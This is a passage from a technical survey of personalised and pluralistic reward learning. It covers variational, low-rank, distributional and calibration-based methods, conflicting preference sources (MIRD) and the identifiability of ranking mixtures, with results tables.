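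The language tests used two datasets, Pets and UltraFeedback. In Pets, two types of simulated people agree that birds are best and rabbits worst, but disagree about cats and dogs. In UltraFeedback, each simulated person judges responses on one criterion. The table gives the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly when using the small language model GPT-2. It includes distributional preference learning, which estimates a spread of rewards for each option but estimates nothing about individuals.

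| Test | Types | Single reward | Distributional | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, disputed pairs | 2 | 63.3 | 70.6 | 100 |
| Pets, all pairs | 2 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback, two criteria | 2 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| UltraFeedback, four criteria | 4 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |

With the larger Llama 2 model, VPL scored 76.4% on the two-criteria test and the single reward 47.2%, in one training run each.

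The single reward could not have done better than 50% on that test, because Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two types agreed, leaving only pairs with one label in each direction. A more useful benchmark is their experiment with one type of person, who judged only honesty. There, a single reward and VPL both scored about 77%. VPL scored only slightly lower than that when it had to infer which of two types a person was, but much lower with four types. Some of the questions in the four-type test don't distinguish between certain types, which may explain part of the drop.

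Poddar and colleagues also flipped some of the answers that the encoder received at test time. VPL still beat the earlier methods when a quarter of the answers were flipped, and giving the encoder more answers made VPL more robust. When half were flipped, the answers contained no information and VPL matched the single reward.

These experiments give only limited evidence for the continuous view. The language tests have two or four types, which is exactly what a finite mixture assumes, and Poddar and colleagues don't compare VPL with a mixture. They also set $\eta$ to 0.0001 for Pets and to zero for UltraFeedback. With no penalty, nothing stops the encoder from shrinking its variance, so the UltraFeedback scores don't test whether VPL's uncertainty about a person is realistic. The people are simulated, and each answers questions from a small fixed set, which had only 16 items in the Llama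 2 experiment.

### Weighted sums of shared rewards

A simpler way to let rewards vary is to give each person their own weights on a few shared base rewards $b_1,\dots,b_K$:

$$r_p(a)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{p,k}\,b_k(a).$$

These methods are called low-rank because a table of every person's reward for every option has rank at most $K$. A finite mixture is the special case in which each person puts all their weight on one base reward. The engineer still has to choose $K$, but the choice matters less than in a mixture because even two base rewards can describe a continuum of people.

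*PAL* (2024) represents each person by an "ideal point", a weighted average of shared prototypes, and assumes that the person prefers the response closer to it. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) implements PAL with a dot product between the response and the ideal point instead of a distance. This makes the reward exactly a weighted sum of base rewards, one per prototype.

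For a new person, the learner can keep the base rewards fixed and estimate only the weights, which takes far less data than training a new reward model. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports that this works with fewer than ten answers from the person on two datasets, Attributes and PRISM. The method improved AUC-ROC, which measures how well a model separates the two possible answers, by 10–15% over a single reward. The win rate of its responses over the original model's also rose, by around 10% on PRISM and over 25% on Attributes. A separate reward model for each person did poorly because it could not use anyone else's data. *LoRe* (2025) also reports better adaptation to new people than its baselines, including when the number of people grows.

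In the running example, the reward gap between $x$ and $y$ is $4w-2$. If the learner already knows the two modes' rewards and only needs to estimate $w$ for a person with $w=0.5$, the standard error after $n$ comparisons is about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, which is 0.16 after ten answers and 0.05 after a hundred. Ten answers are enough to distinguish this person from the two extremes. But $z$ is the best option only for people with $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6, and confirming that this person is in that range takes about a hundred answers.

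*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a comparison of several methods on PersonalLLM, a dataset in which reward models stand in for people. These are the accuracies, in per cent, in the most diverse setting.

| Method | People seen in training | New people | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
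| Single reward | 90.3 | 90.5 | 90.4 |
| VPL | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.6 |
| PAL | 88.8 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| LoRe | 89.4 | 88.6 | 89.0 |
| Reward factorization | 94.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| Variational reward factorization | 95.6 | 95.1 | 95.3 |

The single reward beat all four earlier personal methods overall and in the two less diverse settings. Reward factorization fitted the people in its training data well but lost 13 points on new people. The method in the last row is the paper's own, so other researchers need to confirm its lead. The single reward could reach 90% only because these simulated people agree on most of the test pairs. When people agree this much, a personal method can gain little accuracy and can lose some by misjudging a person's weights.

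### A spread of rewards for each option

VPL and the low-rank methods need data that shows which answers came from the same person. *Distributional Preference Learning* proposes a method that works without this information. Its reward model outputs a distribution over rewards for each option, which should reflect how the reward varies with hidden context, such as who is answering or what instructions they received. Unlike uncertainty due to limited data, this distribution would not shrink to a point even with unlimited data.

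In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $s(a)$, and predicts a choice by imagining an independent draw for each option:

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced reward values. Either version gives a summary of how much hidden context matters:

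$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}[s(a)^2]}.$$

An $r^2$ of 1 means the options explain all the variation in reward, and lower values mean hidden context explains more of it.

The researchers tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which combines two sources. In one, raters chose the more helpful and honest of two chatbot responses, and in the other, they chose the more harmless. In the mean-and-variance version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 on both together. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Merging the sources therefore clearly lowered $r^2$ in both versions, even though the merged data had no labels showing which source each comparison came from.

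They then looked at jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate below is the share of these prompts for which a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. The risk-averse versions score each response by the 1st percentile of its reward distribution instead of the mean.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
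|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single reward | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single reward | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed values, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions that learned a distribution had a higher jailbreak rate than the single reward until the researchers made them risk-averse. The best version then had roughly half the single reward's rate but lost two points of accuracy. In this case, an engineer could instead have kept the source labels and trained separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The distributional method is more useful when nobody recorded what raters were asked to do, or when raters interpreted the same instructions differently.

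The method's main limitation is that it learns a spread for each option separately. If the running example's two modes are equally common, $x$ and $y$ each have a reward of 2 for half the people and 0 for the other half. The spreads would be the same even if the same people liked both. A system can use these spreads to find options that divide people, but not to work out what any one person wants. Random mistakes also widen the spreads, so a low $r^2$ doesn't prove that people disagree.

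### A set of rewards that reproduces the votes

Halpern and colleagues also do without identities, but they keep whole reward functions. They fit a small set of rewards $r_1,\dots,r_K$ with weights $\alpha_k$ and treat each reward as a voter. For any two responses $a$ and $b$, the set's vote for $a$ is

$$\hat p(a,b)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,\mathbf 1\big[r_k(a)>r_k(b)\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The set is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between this vote and the true share of annotators who prefer $a$ is at most $\varepsilon$. A developer could train one language model per reward, then let users choose between them or sample from them according to their weights. Halpern and colleagues prefer a small set to a reward for every person partly because they worry that extreme personalisation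 would create echo chambers.

They prove that $1/(4\varepsilon)$ rewards, rounded up, are always enough to keep the average squared error at or below $\varepsilon$. In the proof, $K$ annotators are drawn at random and their reward functions are weighted equally. If a share $p^*$ of the population prefers $a$, the share of the $K$ rewards that prefer $a$ has variance $p^*(1-p^*)/K$, which is at most $1/(4K)$. The average squared error over draws is therefore at most $1/(4K)$, so at least one draw has an error that low. The root-mean-square error is then at most 10 percentage points with 25 rewards and at most 18 with eight.

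This guarantees that a good set exists but doesn't provide a way to find it, because nobody observes the annotators' reward functions. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even with a single prompt and exact vote shares. They also show that a developer can remove rewards that deviate sharply from the population, but this makes calibration somewhat worse. Their bound is loose when people are closely divided, and can fail to rule out that such outliers hold more than half the weight.

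In practice, they add one reward at a time. The first learns to predict the observed vote shares. Each later one learns to predict the remaining error, and the program then readjusts all the weights. They trained eight rewards this way on each of four datasets.

| Dataset | Pairs | Who votes | Average votes per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | People | 4.0 | 63% |
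| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | Reward models | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | People | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | People | 7.56 | 84% |

On all four datasets, sets of two to four rewards had a lower calibration error on new prompts than any single all-or-nothing voter could achieve. The improvement levelled off at around six rewards. The rewards in a set also ranked new responses differently from each other, though they differed least on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of summaries.

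The single voter is an easy baseline to beat. If annotators split 63–37, a reward that is counted as one full vote has a squared error of at least 0.137. But a Bradley-Terry reward predicts a probability, and a reward gap of 0.53 would match that split exactly. Halpern and colleagues don't report a comparison with these probabilities, so their results don't establish that several rewards reproduce the votes better than an ordinary single reward does.

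The weights are not reliable estimates of how many people hold each view either. In source A of the running example, a calibrated set would give 72.8% of the weight to rewards that score $x$ above $y$, although 80% of people prefer $x$. The definition assumes that each annotator always gives the same answer, so it counts mistakes as disagreement. Small numbers of votes add more noise. If four people voted by tossing coins, the average majority would be 69%, higher than the 63% in MultiPref.

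### What each method needs from a source

| Method | Identifies who gave each answer | Answers per person | Annotators per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | Yes, or at least groups answers by person | Several | One is enough |
| Low-rank rewards | Yes | Several | One is enough |
| Distributional preference learning | No | One is enough | One is enough |
| Pairwise calibration | No | One is enough | Several |

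Few sources meet all these requirements. Most comparisons in the original Reddit TL;DR dataset have only one annotator, so Halpern and colleagues could use just 3,217 pairs. Other datasets include only the majority choice from several votes, so pairwise calibration can't use them. PRISM suits VPL and the low-rank methods, but its annotators each rate different responses, so it gives no vote share for any pair. Developers often merge answers anonymously, and only the distributional method can use the resulting data.

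As published, these methods all learn from comparisons, so none of them can use demonstrations. The low-rank form is the easiest to extend to demonstrations. An engineer can put a person's weighted reward into the softmax for demonstrations and estimate the same weights from both kinds of data. If a source is anonymous, the likelihood can average over a density of weights for that source's population. This density should differ between sources, as mixing coefficients do.

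A harder problem arises when every person appears in only one source. Suppose one source compares answers to coding questions and another compares recipes. The learner may find a base reward for terse code and another for detailed code, and a similar pair for recipes. But it has no evidence about whether people who like terse code also like terse recipes. It could swap the two base rewards on the recipes, swap the recipe raters' weights to match, and predict every recorded answer as well as before. With more base rewards, any invertible mixing of them in one source also leaves the fit unchanged if the raters' weights are adjusted to match. A neural network may still link the two kinds of terseness because the texts look alike, but that link comes from the network's design, not from people's choices.

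People who answer in both sources would supply the missing evidence. Without them, sharing some options between the sources helps, because each base reward must then give a shared option the same score in both. The shared options have to be varied enough to distinguish all the base rewards. Even so, someone who appears in only one source has answered only under its instructions, so their estimated weights will include any effect those instructions had.

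## Keeping a broad belief when sources conflict

The methods so far all assume that their response models are correct. When two sources imply different rewards, the learner either finds one reward that fits both or infers that people differ. But the conflict may instead arise because one of the response models is wrong.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A method that learns from her words assigns high probability to her preferring toast, while one that learns from her choices assigns high probability to cake. She may have said "toast" only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to the cake. At least one method is wrong despite its high confidence, and it is unclear which. They propose a broader belief that leaves her preference open until the learner has more information.

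Conflicts like Alice's occur in real data, and can arise even when the same people supplied both sources. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people in the PRISM dataset said they valued in a chatbot's responses with how they rated 29,347 responses. People who said an attribute mattered to them tended to prefer models that other people considered good at it, but they did not favour individual responses in which text-based measures found more of that attribute.

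### Why multiplying the evidence fails

Let $w$ be how much more Alice values toast than cake. Suppose her words give a normal belief about $w$ with mean 3 and variance 1, and her choices give one with mean −3 and variance 1. With a flat prior, Bayesian fusion multiplies the two:

$$\mathcal N(w;\,3,\,1)\times\mathcal N(w;\,-3,\,1)\;\propto\;\mathcal N\big(w;\,0,\,\tfrac12\big).$$

Each source assigns only 2.3% probability to values of $w$ between −1 and 1, but their product assigns that range 84%. The result is a fairly confident belief that Alice hardly cares, which neither source supports.

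Before rescaling, the product of the two beliefs has a total area about 8,100 times smaller than if they had agreed, which is evidence that they conflict. Rescaling the product to an area of 1 removes that evidence. The variance is also ½ no matter how far apart the two means are, so a worse conflict never makes the learner less confident.

O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, explain that when sources conflict, normal models typically produce a compromise, even one that contradicts every source. With heavy-tailed distributions, which allow for occasional large errors, the combined belief usually stays close to one source, and the other has less influence as the conflict grows. If Alice's choices get a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution and her words stay normal, the combined belief peaks at about 2.7, so the learner follows her words. If both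 get Cauchy distributions, the belief has two peaks, near 2.8 and −2.8. The engineer's choice of tails can therefore determine which source the learner follows.

The learner could also average the two beliefs instead of multiplying them, which *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) calls a mixture, or linear pooling. An equal average keeps the peaks at 3 and −3 and has a standard deviation of about 3.2, compared with 0.7 for the product. *bayprior* (2026), which covers ways to combine experts' beliefs, measures the overlap between beliefs with a coefficient from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). For Alice's two sources, the coefficient is 0.01. *bayprior* cautions that when the overlap is this small, pooling may hide a real disagreement that should be reported separately.

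### What a useful broad belief needs

A belief can be too broad to act on, so its best shape depends on how it will be used. Krasheninnikov and colleagues assume an agent that maximises expected reward and can learn more as it goes. It can't learn everything before it acts, because a household robot that had to ask about wall paint before baking a cake would be impractical. Their method starts from two finished reward functions, each a weighted sum of features, and they list four properties that the combined belief should have.

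The first property allows for errors in individual features. For example, one input may have the right weight for taste and the wrong one for cost, while the other has the reverse. The belief should therefore give some probability to every reward that takes each weight from one input or the other. If the inputs differ on $n$ features, there are $2^n$ such rewards.

The belief should also cover trade-offs that fall between those the inputs imply. Suppose an assistant can book Alice one of four flights: 9 hours for 1 dollar, 5 hours for 2 dollars, 2 hours for 6 dollars, or 1 hour for 9 dollars. She asks for the shortest flight, which the assistant interprets as valuing an hour at 9 dollars, but her past bookings suggest 11 cents. The fastest flight is best at 9 dollars an hour, and the cheapest is best at 11 cents. But if she values an hour at between 25 cents and 1.33 dollars, the five-hour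 flight is best, and between 1.33 and 3 dollars, the two-hour flight is. If the belief covers these intermediate values, the assistant has a reason to ask Alice before booking.

The third property is that the belief should be informative about what to do. If both inputs lead a robot to wash dishes with soap, it shouldn't need to ask whether to use soap. In the strong version, whenever the two inputs lead to the same expected amount of a feature, every reward in the belief must lead to that amount too. The medium version applies only when the inputs agree on the expected amounts of all features, and the weak version applies only when all the mixes agree on them. Any version can cause harm if both inputs agree on something bad.

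Finally, the belief should lead to each input's behaviour about equally often. Otherwise an input with larger numbers could crowd out the other.

No belief can fully satisfy all four properties. Covering every mix can mean allowing behaviour that neither input would produce, which the strong version of the third property rules out.

### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), combines the behaviours that the inputs produce instead of their weights. It builds on Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, who treat a reward written by an engineer as evidence about what the engineer wants. That evidence is most reliable in the environments the engineer had in mind. MIRD draws one reward from the combined belief as follows:

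1. Draw a share $b$ between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. Each one comes from an agent that optimises the first input with probability $b$, and otherwise from an agent that optimises the second.
3. Fit a single reward to the whole set with maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. This finds a reward whose softmax policy produces the same average features as the trajectories.

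Repeating these steps gives a sample of rewards. The third step is ordinary pooling, and in the running example the pooled reward depended on how much data each source happened to supply. MIRD varies each source's share of the data and keeps all the resulting rewards.

Write $\mathcal F^\theta$ for the expected features when an agent optimises reward $\theta$. Every reward in MIRD's belief satisfies

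$$\mathcal F^{\theta}=\alpha\,\mathcal F^{\tilde\theta^1}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal F^{\tilde\theta^2},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1,$$

where $\tilde\theta^1$ and $\tilde\theta^2$ are the inputs. The true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, so following any reward in the belief earns at least as much as following the worse input. However, this guarantee covers an agent that follows a single reward from the belief. It doesn't cover one that maximises the average over the whole belief, which is the agent they have in mind.

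MIRD can also rule out a good compromise. Suppose the inputs are the two modes' rewards in the running example, and each option is a feature. A near-perfect optimiser picks $x$ under one input and $y$ under the other, so every reward in MIRD's belief leads to $x$, $y$ or a random choice between them. But if each input has a 50% chance of being right, $z$ has the highest expected reward, 1.2, compared with 1 for either $x$ or $y$.

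A variant called MIRD-IF, for "independent features", simulates agents that optimise any of the feature-by-feature mixes. This produces a broader belief, but the number of mixes doubles with each feature on which the two rewards differ, and would reach 8,192 if they differed on all 13 features of the banana task.

The table compares both methods with five simpler ones that work directly on the weights.

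| Method | Covers every mix | Covers trade-offs | Informative | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the inputs (one reward) | No | No | Medium | No |
| Normal distribution around the midpoint | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Weighted averages of the inputs | No | No | Medium | Roughly |
| Weighted averages of the mixes | Yes | Yes | Weak | Roughly |
| Equal probability on each mix | Yes | No | Weak | Yes |
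| MIRD | No | No | Strong | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes |

### Cake, toast or pasta

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested these beliefs in a small simulated kitchen. A robot can turn flour into dough, and then the dough into cake or avocado toast. It can also turn flour directly into pasta. It can't undo any of these steps.

The robot plans with a modified form of attainable utility preservation, a method that discourages actions which close off other goals. In state $s$ it chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

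$$Q(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathbb E_r\big[\max\big(Q_r(s,\varnothing)-Q_r(s,a),\,0\big)\big].$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run reward expected after action $a$, $Q_r$ is the same quantity under a reward $r$ drawn from the belief, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. A larger $\lambda$ makes the robot more cautious. This version penalises only the next action for its impact, while the original method penalises the whole plan. The robot can therefore start a recipe and stop just before a step that would rule out another dish.

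In one test, the first input gave cake a reward of 3 and toast 0, the second gave the reverse, and both gave pasta 1. MIRD and the weighted averages of the inputs led the robot to make dough, because neither input would lead it to make pasta. The four methods that cover mixes of the two inputs' rewards, including MIRD-IF and the normal distribution, led it to keep the flour, because one mix gives cake and toast 0 and pasta 1, so pasta might be best. The sum of the inputs led it to cook cake or toast without keeping other options open.

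The robot should keep the flour if individual weights in the inputs may be wrong, but make dough if each input at least produces good behaviour for some task. Krasheninnikov and colleagues score the same test under both assumptions, so it illustrates the trade-off between caution and informativeness but can't show which choice is right.

In another test, both inputs favoured cake. One gave it a reward of 1, and the other, which the learner had inferred from a cake already in the kitchen, gave it about 0.1. Every method except the normal distribution led the robot to bake another cake. The normal distribution's belief about cake had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves a 22% chance that cake is bad. A fixed variance is therefore too narrow for Alice's conflict and too wide here.

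The last test examined balance when one input gave toast a reward of 1 and the other gave cake a reward between 0.01 and 0.7. The robot should make dough and then stop. If cake's reward is 0.1, a weighted average favours cake only when the cake input gets more than 91% of the weight, which happens about 20% of the time under the Beta distribution used in these tests. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to let toast's larger reward overwhelm cake's.

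Sometimes, though, they led the robot to do nothing. If the robot makes toast in every simulated trajectory, the fitted reward can be negative for cake and even for dough. Such one-sided sets are common because the Beta distribution gives more weight to shares near 0 and 1. About 35% of ten-trajectory sets would contain only one kind of behaviour.

These results come from a tiny environment whose rules the robot knows, with five random seeds per test and mostly hand-written rewards. The researchers expect intermediate trade-offs to matter most when a robot uses its beliefs to choose questions, but they did not test this. They also warn that MIRD could require too much computation in realistic environments, because each sample needs a full reward fit.

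### One unknown reward or several real ones

MIRD's $b$ represents the learner's uncertainty about a single reward. Although it resembles a mixing coefficient, it does not measure the share of people who hold each reward.

Suppose a learner gives the mode 1 reward a weight of 0.8 and the mode 2 reward a weight of 0.2. The expected rewards are 1.6 for $x$, 1.2 for $z$ and 0.4 for $y$, whether the weights are probabilities or shares of the population. But the outcomes differ if a system gives $x$ to 1,000 users. If the weights are probabilities, there is a 20% chance that all 1,000 get a reward of 0. If they are shares, about 200 users get 0 and the rest get 2.

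What the system learns from a question also depends on whether users share the same reward. Suppose one user picks $y$ over $x$. If everyone shares one unknown reward, the probability of mode 1 falls from 80% to 35% for all 1,000 users, and a few more answers will make the system nearly certain of the mode. If people differ, the probability falls to 35% for that user, and the system learns little about anyone else. It then needs to find out each person's mode before it can give $x$ to some and $y$ to others, so that everyone gets a reward of 2.

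If the system has to act before it can ask, hedging may be sensible. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which extends inverse reward design, describes several cautious rules, including one that maximises the worst-case reward. That rule would choose $z$, which guarantees a reward of 1.2. With a varied population, $z$ is mainly useful when everyone must receive the same option.

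An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, apply the distinction to home assistants, though without experiments. An assistant may not know what one person wants, may not know who is in the room, or may know that two people want incompatible things. These situations can produce similar predictions. An and colleagues suggest that the assistant ask in the first case and, in the second, wait until it has identified the people. When people disagree, it could point out the conflict, suggest a reversible compromise or follow a rule the household has already agreed on. They add that a single person may have no stable preference, so further questions may not help the assistant predict that person's choice.

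People whose rewards differ may also have less reason to be honest. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people act and then maximises the sum of their payoffs. Any of them may gain by misleading the robot about what they want, so the robot can't always treat their behaviour as reliable evidence of their rewards.

Some recent methods treat disagreement between people as uncertainty about one reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) models several annotators' scores as noisy samples of the same reward and lowers confidence in actions whose scores vary. In source A of the running example, $x$ has an average reward of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8 across people. A penalty of more than half a standard deviation would put $z$ first, even though every person has a clear preference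 and $z$ is nobody's favourite. The penalty may still be sensible if the annotators were careless.

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) represents the two separately. Each of its reward models outputs a distribution of scores to represent variation in human preferences, while disagreement among several such models represents a lack of knowledge. This still wouldn't solve Alice's problem, because if all the models are built on the assumption that people mean what they say, their scores can agree and still be wrong.

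Another option is to vary behaviour in proportion to the weights. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy on a distribution over possible rewards and reports that the policy covers each reward's best actions in proportion to that reward's weight. This is useful if a person can choose from several outputs, but it lowers the average reward if the system gets only one attempt. In the example, choosing $x$ 80% of the time and $y$ 20% of the time earns 1.36 on average, while always choosing $x$ earns 1.6.

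### When widening is worth the cost

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) construct small biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, which gives some support to keeping a broad belief. But they also identify assumptions they consider reasonable, under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. If those assumptions hold, improving the human model may be a better use of effort than widening the belief.

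The type of response model also matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a theoretical result that the softmax model tolerates a fairly wide range of errors, while a model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates none.

When the response models are right, keeping a broad belief wastes information. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that if each of two sources settles something about the reward that the other leaves open, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either alone. Baur and colleagues rely on this kind of benefit, but their test with faulty demonstrations shows how much harm a single wrong response model can do.

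An engineer may also have a reason to trust one source more. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people conveyed their preferences to an AI model more effectively through choices than through written instructions, mainly because they found it hard to put their preferences into words. MIRD can use such evidence by way of a Beta distribution that favours one input. For Alice, that would mean more weight on cake, which would be a mistake if she really is trying to eat more healthily.

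## Whether the modes and their number can be recovered

An engineer can fit a mixture to any dataset, but two different mixtures may predict exactly the same data. A model is identifiable if this happens only when the mixtures differ just in how their modes are named. Unlimited data would then reveal the true parameters, up to those names. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) notes that much of the literature assumes identifiability without formally defining it.

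Li and colleagues give a small example with four responses, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Suppose that people never make mistakes and that each population splits evenly between two orders:

| | Half the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | $a\succ b\succ c\succ d$ | $b\succ a\succ d\succ c$ |
| Population 2 | $a\succ b\succ d\succ c$ | $b\succ a\succ c\succ d$ |

If people rank only $a$, $b$ and $c$, half of each population answers $a\succ b\succ c$ and the other half $b\succ a\succ c$. The populations also match on every other set of three and on every pair. Rankings of two or three items therefore show that people disagree about $a$ and $b$, and about $c$ and $d$, but not whether the people who prefer $a$ to $b$ also prefer $c$ to $d$. Finding that out takes a ranking of all four.

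### How many items people must rank together

*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that a mixture of $k$ modes over $m$ items is not identifiable if $m\le 2k-1$, even when everyone ranks all the items. This means that some mixtures, though not necessarily all, produce the same distribution of rankings as a different mixture of $k$ modes.

The construction gives a simple case with two modes and three items. Everyone values two of the items equally, and only the reward of the third item, $a$, varies.

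| | Share of people | Chance that they rank $a$ first |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 70% | 40% |
| | 30% | 80% |
| Population 2 | 20% | 20% |
| | 80% | 60% |

Everyone in population 1 likes $a$ more than the other two items, and so puts it first more than the third of the time expected from an indifferent person. A fifth of population 2 likes $a$ less than the other items. In both populations, however, $a$ comes first in 52.0% of rankings, second in 29.3% and third in 18.7%. Because the other two items are tied, only the position of $a$ is informative, so we can't tell from any number of these rankings whether anyone likes $a$ less than the other items.

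The general proof also ties all the items except one. Each mode is then described by a list of $m$ probabilities, one for each position of the remaining item. If $2k>m$, any $2k$ such lists are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them is zero. Moving the negative terms to the other side of the equation gives two mixtures with the same distribution over rankings. Zhao and colleagues choose the lists and weights so that each side has exactly $k$ modes.

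They also prove that two modes are always identifiable from rankings of four or more items, and conjecture that $2k$ items are enough for any $k$. For six or more items, they prove a weaker property called generic identifiability when

$$k\le\Big\lfloor\frac{m-2}{2}\Big\rfloor!$$

In a generically identifiable model, the parameter values that cannot be recovered from the data, if there are any, form a set of measure zero. Rewards and shares drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never fall in that set.

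| Items ranked together | Not identifiable with | Proven at least generically identifiable with |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 or more modes | up to 2 modes |
| 6 | 4 or more modes | up to 2 modes |
| 8 | 5 or more modes | up to 6 modes |

For four items, the factorial formula allows only one mode, so the 2 in the table comes from the separate result for two modes. With eight items, five or six modes appear in both columns because their exceptions are rare. But if a mixture is close to an exception, for example because several items are nearly tied, it would take a great deal of data to distinguish it from another mixture that produces almost the same data.

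Zhao and colleagues apply their results to an earlier study that fitted four voting blocs to Irish election data with five candidates. Four modes over five items are not identifiable, and the generic identifiability result requires at least six items. A different set of blocs might therefore fit the votes equally well.

These theorems assume that people rank every item. A robot can choose from hundreds of trajectories, so Myers and colleagues extend the generic result to any larger collection from which people rank $K$ items at a time. The limit on the number of modes is the same, with $K$ in place of $m$. This can work partly because the sets overlap, so the learner can recover the modes within each set of six trajectories and then match them across sets through the trajectories they share. But the guarantee requires unlimited rankings of every possible set, and in each of their user studies,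 Myers and colleagues fitted the models to only 15 queries at a time.

### Whether comparisons are enough

Comparisons alone can fail to separate the modes. However, *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that two Bradley-Terry modes over at least five items are generically identifiable from anonymous comparisons alone, even if the learner doesn't know the shares.

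Four items are too few to recover a mixture of two modes. They form six pairs, so even unlimited data provide only six win rates, while the mixture has seven unknowns (three reward differences for each mode and one share). Five items provide ten win rates for nine unknowns. That doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues rewrite the problem as a system of polynomial equations. They check one numerical case with computer algebra and find only the true mixture and the same mixture with the modes' names swapped. A theorem from algebraic geometry extends this to almost all other cases, and induction extends it to more items.

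The result covers only two modes and doesn't establish how much data a learner needs. It also requires people to compare the same five items with one another. Preference data for language models often have only two responses per prompt, so the learner must rely on the reward model to connect different prompts.

Chidambaram and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that one comparison per person cannot reveal hidden types however many people answer. Their counterexample is a population in which half the people have reward $r$ and half have $-r$. Since $\sigma(t)+\sigma(-t)=1$, every comparison splits 50–50 whatever $r$ is, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. The running example would be such a case if everyone gave $z$ a reward of 1 instead of 1.2 and the modes were equally common.

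There is no contradiction, because exactly opposite rewards with exactly equal shares are one of the rare exceptions for two modes. The problem is much more general if rewards vary continuously. Suppose 10% of a population splits evenly between $r$ and $-r$. Changing these people's rewards to $3r$ and $-3r$ would not change any win rate. A smooth spread of rewards in both directions always contains balanced groups like this, so anonymous comparisons cannot determine the spread.

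A choice among three options can reveal disagreement that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose one option has a reward of 2 for half the people and −2 for the rest, while two other options have a reward of 0 for everyone. People then choose the divisive option 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% if they were all indifferent. If it were paired with just one of the other options, people would choose it 50% of the time whether they were divided or indifferent.

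Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem from econometrics which shows that one choice among three or more options per person, from unlimited people, can determine the whole distribution of rewards. It has four main conditions:

- The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and only the weights differ between people.
- The options' features vary continuously over a region that includes zero.
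- A person's weights are independent of the options they see.
- The distribution of weights does not have very heavy tails. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.

This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' proof that three items are too few for two modes. Their proof concerns three fixed items, to which each mode can assign any rewards, whereas the econometric theorem requires choices from infinitely many sets of three items, all explained by the same few weights.

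These conditions are hard to meet for language models because responses are separate texts and engineers seldom know the relevant features in advance. Merging data sources can also violate independence, as it can for EM-DPO. Chidambaram and colleagues leave the case of nonlinear rewards open.

The idea was tested on three simulated personalities, two of which had exactly opposite rewards. These two each made up 30% of the population, and every person answered once. The table gives the accuracy of the best model for each personality.

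| Accuracy (%) | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
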